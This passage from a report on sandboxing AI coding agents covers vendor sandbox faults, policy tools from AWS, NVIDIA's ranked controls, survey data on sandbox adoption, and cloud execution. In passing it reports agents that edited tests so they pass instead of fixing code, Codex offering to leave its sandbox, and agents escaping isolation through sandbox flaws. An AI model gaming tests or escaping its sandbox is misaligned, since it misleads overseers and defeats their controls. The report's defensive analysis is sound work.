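Vendors let work continue without protection because a problem with the sandbox could otherwise stop it. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a fault in June 2026 that stopped flows from starting in new projects with the default settings. After a change to those settings, flows needed a type of connection that the sandbox's proxy didn't support. Projects with the sandbox on couldn't use the agent until GitLab released a fix. A company that makes the sandbox compulsory has to accept occasional failures like this one, and a vendor with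 millions of users may prefer logging a warning to dealing with many complaints.

Users can also switch protection off one command at a time. In the tests of hidden damage, Codex offered to leave its sandbox in all 11 cases. The YoloFS paper found that repeated offers like these push people to disable the sandbox altogether.

An advertised protection may not work as the user expects. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source assistants that can use a person's files and accounts. Several of the assistants' protections failed in tests, even against attackers with modest abilities. The researchers concluded that running these assistants securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. They chose this type of assistant because it is unusually open to extensions, so the results may not apply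 to Codex or Claude Code.

Testing the sandbox directly is more reliable than checking its settings page. GitLab shows its customers how to write a flow that tests the sandbox's limits and prints the results. The traveller could ask the agent to run a command that reads a harmless file elsewhere in the home folder. If the command returns the file's contents, the sandbox isn't protecting that folder.

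### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Even a working sandbox with a short allowlist treats each action separately. It may be fine for an agent to read a folder of customer records or to post a message to colleagues, but not to post a message after reading the records.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has released two open-source tools that show the difference. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes the earlier one, Rex. Scripts in Rex can't contact the operating system directly. Rex first checks each attempt to open a file or use the network against a written policy, and a refused operation never reaches the kernel. The policy can control single operations precisely, such as by letting an agent read a log but not delete it.

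The newer tool also keeps a record of what the agent has done. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, it confines the agent with Seatbelt, the Mac sandbox that Cursor also uses, and sends shell commands, Python code, MCP calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that write to one shared history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file from the customer folder, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read it. The checkpoints allow an action only if a rule permits it.

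AWS's other examples limit how much an agent can do. An agent handling a technical fault can post up to three messages to the chat service Slack in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait before trying again. Another rule limits a payment service to $100 a day. The service could still be misused, but a weekend's losses would be at most $200.

A third rule lets the agent publish code only after the tests pass. The rule offers less protection if the agent can also edit the tests. Several of the 290 damage reports describe agents that changed a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program.

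Strands Box would suit the traveller, who could forbid all network traffic once the agent has opened a receipt. But if the user gives the agent direct access to a folder in the tool's settings, the operating system enforces that access and the shared history doesn't record it. The traveller would have to leave the receipts folder out of those settings so that the agent could reach it only through the checkpoints.

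Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's post about the design, acknowledges a larger drawback. Strands Box relies on more code than a plain sandbox, including two complicated interpreters, and "more code means more opportunity for bugs". A bug in either interpreter could let an action bypass the rules. AWS says it has tested this code extensively, but the tool is still a preview and runs only on recent Macs.

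The rules are also hard to write. Brooker says the best coding agents already write them well, but that means asking a model to draft the limits on a model. Someone should at least test whether the rules block a few forbidden actions before relying on them.

### Which controls NVIDIA puts first

Few users will adopt every measure described here. NVIDIA's team ranks its controls by how well they stop the most serious attacks that begin with prompt injection. It calls three mandatory and recommends six more.

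| Control | NVIDIA's rating | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to approved destinations | Mandatory | Theft of data, remote control of the machine |
| Block writing outside the workspace | Mandatory | Changes to files that other programs run |
| Block changes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Hooks and MCP servers that run outside the sandbox |
| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Discovery of secrets and private files |
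| Put the whole code editor in the sandbox | Recommended | Anything the editor starts by itself |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Damage from a flaw in the kernel |
| Ask every time the agent needs an exception | Recommended | Reuse of an old approval for a new purpose |
| Keep credentials out of the agent's reach | Recommended | Theft of keys and passwords |
| Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Build-up of old code and secrets |

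NVIDIA recommends that the operating system enforce the limits, rather than the harness. It also advises companies to keep a list of forbidden files that stay blocked even if an employee approves a prompt to allow access.

The ranking makes sense for attacks, and blocking reads may be only a recommendation because the network block is mandatory. But for someone whose laptop holds medical records, blocking reads probably belongs with the mandatory controls, because the model's provider receives whatever a script prints even when the network is blocked.

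Asking the user to approve every exception to the sandbox's limits is likely to cause approval fatigue unless exceptions are rare. If the agent needs one every few minutes, it would be better to change the limits.

A separate kernel is recommended because sandboxes have bugs too. Agents have escaped through flaws in their isolation, including in the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

NVIDIA's guidance deliberately leaves out harm from a model's inaccurate output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. So its list omits backups and version control, although they would have helped in many of the 290 reports. An agent could run under all nine controls and still overwrite the only record of last month's expenses in `output`, so the traveller should keep a copy somewhere the agent can't write to.

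## Why do many users go without a sandbox, and is the cloud a better place?

Most users of coding agents apparently don't use a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) describes a survey he ran before building a microVM sandbox for Macs, also called SideKernel. Of the 80 people who responded, 68 used coding agents. Of those, 26 currently used a sandbox, seven had stopped and 35 had never used one.

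The 35 who had never used one could choose several reasons.

| Reason | People | Share of the 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 | 60.0% |
| Not aware of any good options | 11 | 31.4% |
| Benefit doesn't seem worth the effort | 9 | 25.7% |
| The agent's built-in sandbox is sufficient | 7 | 20.0% |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 | 11.4% |

Most users without a sandbox had never thought about using one. Effort mattered more to people who had used one. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

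Counting the seven people who relied on a built-in sandbox would raise the share of sandbox users from 38% to 49%. But some of the seven may have had no sandbox running, because 59 of the 68 people used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

Prasakis calls the survey informal and warns against generalising from it. He recruited people through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He expects the share among users in general to be much lower than 38%. Even a random sample of 68 people would only have placed the true figure between about 28% and 50%.

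Larger sources give only indirect evidence. Haugland reported in February 2026 that a third of Cursor requests on supported platforms ran in its sandbox. That figure covers far more activity than Prasakis's survey, but it counts requests, so one heavy user can outweigh many light ones. Stack Overflow's April survey asked about blocking unapproved changes, which a permission prompt can do without a sandbox. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, but it asked how much of their code agents write.

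Programmers, at least, already know how to use containers. Docker (2025) found that 92% of respondents in the IT industry used them, compared with 30% in other industries. Docker sells container software, so its respondents may be unusually keen on containers. The 30% figure matters because, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out, desktop agents are spreading to analysts, marketers and managers.

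### What people find difficult

Among the 33 people who had used a sandbox, eight had trouble with networking, eight had to set everything up again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

Setting everything up again is mostly a problem with containers and virtual machines, because they have their own files. A programmer's laptop may hold years of installed tools, keyboard shortcuts, saved logins and settings files. A new container has none of these unless somebody adds them. The agent may fail to run the project's tests because a program is missing, or fail to download a private library because nobody has logged in. Anything it installs may also disappear when the user deletes the container.

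A sandbox that uses the laptop's own programs avoids much of this, but it still has to be configured. Anthropic tells users who want to enclose a whole Claude Code session on Linux to install three supporting programs, allow writing to the project and several of Claude Code's own folders, and list the domains the session needs. Some of those folders must exist before the first launch, or the permission to write to them has no effect. If the settings file is missing, the sandbox still starts, but it blocks the network, so Claude Code can't reach its model.

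The networking complaints often concern programs that run on the user's own machine. Suppose an agent builds a website and starts a small web server to test it. The programmer would normally open an address such as `localhost:5000` in a browser. `localhost` means "this computer", and 5000 is a port, a number that directs the connection to the right program. But inside a container or microVM, "this computer" is the sandbox, so the laptop's browser can't find the website. The user has to forward the port, which means setting the sandbox software to pass connections through. Three of the products Prasakis tested allow this only before the sandbox starts, when the user may not know which port the agent will choose.

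If the sandbox turns the network off, the agent also can't install a missing library, and the error may look like a fault in the library. The user then has to work out which sites to allow. One package can depend on dozens of others, possibly from several sites, so it's tempting to allow every site.

File sharing causes trouble because a sandboxed agent can open only the files the user has shared with it. A screenshot on the desktop may be the quickest way to show the agent a bug, but the agent can't open it unless the user shares it. Shared folders don't always work normally either. Many programming tools reload a project when they are notified that a file has changed. Prasakis got five sandboxes working and tested whether an edit on the Mac triggered this notification inside them, and all five failed.

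Built-in sandboxes can also disrupt work. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum reported that the sandbox made a routine command wait for approval and, in another case, that sandbox processes multiplied until they used up the machine's resources. The threads were short and had few readers, so they don't show how common such faults are.

### How two products try to remove the difficulties

SideKernel is designed to make the sandbox feel like the user's own Mac. Typing `sclaude` in a project folder starts a new microVM, mounts that folder and opens Claude Code inside. It copies in the user's Claude add-ons and uses the login already on the Mac, while a proxy keeps the credential itself outside the sandbox. If the agent starts a web server, SideKernel forwards the port automatically. The agent can request a file from elsewhere on the Mac, but the user has to approve the request outside the sandbox.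 A `save` command keeps installed programs for later sessions.

Some of these conveniences reduce protection. Prasakis acknowledges that automatic forwarding would let a malicious agent offer a harmful service on the user's Mac, and that the agent can destroy anything in the mounted folder.

Docker Sandboxes takes more manual steps in some places but gives the user more control over the network. It lists the domains the agent has contacted and lets the user allow or block them while the agent runs. It comes with several agents installed, including Codex and Claude Code, whereas SideKernel supports only Claude Code.

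Prasakis compared five products on 23 tests of whether a feature existed.

| Difficulty | Tests | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes | Each of three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Networking | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Setting up | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 19 | 19 | 12 |

The products have equal totals but different strengths. The totals also don't measure ease of use, because a product passed a test if it had a documented way to do the job, however awkward. Prasakis noted the awkwardness separately, but nobody else tried the tasks.

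He also tested his own product and chose the tests. Two of them concern copying and pasting in Claude Code, and only SideKernel passed those. But he was lenient with Docker Sandboxes, which he passed on a file-sharing test even though it needs a command typed on the Mac and the test's written definition rules that out. On a strict reading, Docker would have scored 18.

Neither total says anything about how well the isolation works. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

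### What isolation costs in time and memory

Haugland says Cursor rejected virtual machines because of start-up delay and memory use, but gives no measurements. A new Docker container took about a quarter of a second to run a trivial command in Wang and Zheng's tests, and a microVM starts within hundreds of milliseconds. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker, the company's microVM software, could start a microVM in about an eighth of a second and added less than 5 MB of memory overhead for each one. They built it for servers, so a laptop may not match those figures.

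A user would hardly notice a half-second delay at the start of an hour-long session. If the harness started a new microVM for each of 50 commands, the delays would add up to 25 seconds.

Memory is more likely to be a problem on a laptop, because the programs inside the microVM need far more than the 5 MB that Firecracker adds. Three agents in separate 4 GB microVMs could use 12 GB of a 16 GB laptop's memory.

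Still, only four of the 33 experienced users in Prasakis's survey complained about speed, while eight complained about setting everything up again. Preinstalling people's tools in a microVM would probably persuade more of them to use one than making it faster would.

### What changes when the commands run in the cloud

Remote execution runs the commands on somebody else's computer. In a Claude Code cloud session, for example, they run on a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. Commands there can't reach the files on the user's laptop, and the user doesn't have to install a sandbox or give up any of the laptop's memory.

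Users still have to set up their projects in the cloud, because a remote machine also starts without their tools and logins. Some vendors try to make it easier to move between a local machine and the cloud. Docker's Cloud Sandboxes, for example, let a user start an agent on a laptop and move it to the cloud with one command.

Running commands remotely also changes which files the provider receives. A local agent normally sends the model's provider only what the model reads. With a remote agent, the user has to upload everything the commands might need, including files the model never reads. Claude Code can fetch a project from GitHub or upload it from the user's laptop. A Git project may also contain old versions of its files, which can still include a password that someone deleted last year.

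With a cloud sandbox, the user has to trust the company that runs the machine to keep customers apart and to delete their files. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a service from Alibaba's cloud division that gives each session its own virtual machine and destroys it, with all its files, at the end. This is the company's description of its own design, not the result of an outside test. Cloudflare lets a program reconnect to the same sandbox later by name, which is convenient for long jobs. Before uploading anything private, a user should find out whether the service destroys the sandbox after each session and how long it keeps any copies.

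Accounts the user connects remain exposed, as Jason Lemkin's deleted database showed. When an AgentBay agent reaches a login page, it can pause while a person takes control of the remote screen and types the password. The agent doesn't need to know the password, but it may be able to use the account afterwards.

A remote sandbox also needs network limits. GitLab warns that every service on an allowlist extends what an agent can reach, because an agent that takes over a service can use that service's connections.

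### Public code, client files and a weather station

The cloud suits someone who maintains a public programming project. Anyone can already download the code, so uploading it reveals nothing. The cloud is especially suitable if the agent reads bug reports from strangers, because an instruction hidden in a report would take effect on a machine with no private files. The main thing to protect is the maintainer's permission to publish code. The agent should have access to only that project, and the maintainer should review its changes before releasing them.

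An accountant with 40 clients' records in one folder has more reason to work locally. If a job concerns only one client, uploading the folder would still give the provider all 40 sets of records. The accountant could instead copy that client's files to a new folder and start a local sandbox that can't read the others, though the model's provider would still receive whatever the model read. If the client's contract forbids sharing the records with any outside company, neither arrangement is acceptable. Claude Code can run a cloud session's commands on a firm's own machines, but the text still goes to whichever provider runs the model. The accountant would therefore have to use a model on the firm's own hardware or do the job without an agent.

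A hobbyist who programs a weather station plugged into a laptop can't do the whole job in the cloud, because a remote machine has no access to the laptop's USB port. A local microVM may need extra configuration to reach the device. Operating-system rules are often a better fit because they let the agent use the tools already on the laptop. They are often a better fit for writing a Mac app too, since SideKernel runs Linux and can't test one. The agent could also write and build the weather station's program in a sandbox, and the hobbyist could then copy it to the device by hand.

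### Who should switch the sandbox on?

Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have built-in sandboxes now (Cornelißen 2026, *Agenten-Sandbox*), but not all are on by default. The table shows some defaults in late 2026.

| Product | Sandbox by default? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Commands write only in the workspace; no network |
| Cursor | Yes, though users can choose to approve every action instead | No network |
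| Zed, a code editor | Yes, for the agent's command line and its tool for fetching web pages | No writing outside the project or to `.git`; no network |
| Claude Code | No | Permission rules and the automatic reviewer |
| GitLab's automated flows | Yes, if the sandbox can start | Writing in the working folder and a temporary one; approved domains |

The Cursor entry is based on *Agent Sandboxing*, a forum announcement for Cursor 2.0. Zed calls sandboxing the best available way to constrain an agent, because nobody has worked out how to get agents to judge what the user would want.

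The one good argument for leaving the choice to users is that they know which folders are confidential and which tools the job needs, while a company setting a default can only guess. But users have to know they have a choice, and 21 of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox had never considered one, in a group with many security professionals. Someone without that background, like the traveller with three receipts, is even less likely to think of it.

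The agent's maker is better placed to do the technical work. It controls the harness, can test the sandbox with common tools, and can turn it on for everyone at once. But a default sandbox breaks some people's work, and those people complain or switch to another product. Codex's broad read access is one way to limit the breakage.

A weaker sandbox that is on by default may prevent more harm than a stronger one that few people install. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a microVM would stop 95% of serious losses but only one user in ten sets it up, while a simpler sandbox would stop 60% and nine in ten users leave it on. If both groups face the same risks, the microVM prevents 9.5% of all losses and the simpler sandbox prevents 54%. This makes Anthropic's decision to leave its sandbox off by default hard to defend for ordinary users. Its automatic reviewer is on, but Anthropic describes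 the reviewer as a check on individual actions, not an isolation boundary.

Operating system makers share the responsibility. Cursor's Mac sandbox depends on Seatbelt, which Apple has deprecated. On Windows, Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows, and Haugland says Cursor is working with Microsoft on better foundations. OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox. Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows, so Anthropic advises people who want one to use WSL2. If Apple and Microsoft offered a supported sandbox for agents, agent makers wouldn't each have to build their own, and small companies could offer the same protection as large ones.

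An operating system can't detect that a job concerns three receipts, but it could ask the user to choose a folder when an agent starts and block access to everything else. A phone can similarly give an app selected photographs instead of the whole library. Most people could choose a folder correctly without knowing anything about containers.

Employers can use centrally managed settings to require Claude Code's built-in sandbox for their staff. Claude Code can't enforce the use of containers or virtual machines, so an organisation that prefers those has to use its own device-management software to stop people from running the agent outside them.

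Under the terms of AgentBay, a remote service, as Piao and colleagues describe them, Alibaba is responsible for keeping the sandbox isolated, while the customer is responsible for what happens inside it and for the agent's resistance to prompt injection. This is reasonable for a company that builds its own agent. But someone who subscribes to a finished agent can't retrain the model or rewrite the harness, so the agent's maker should remain responsible for its resistance to prompt injection.
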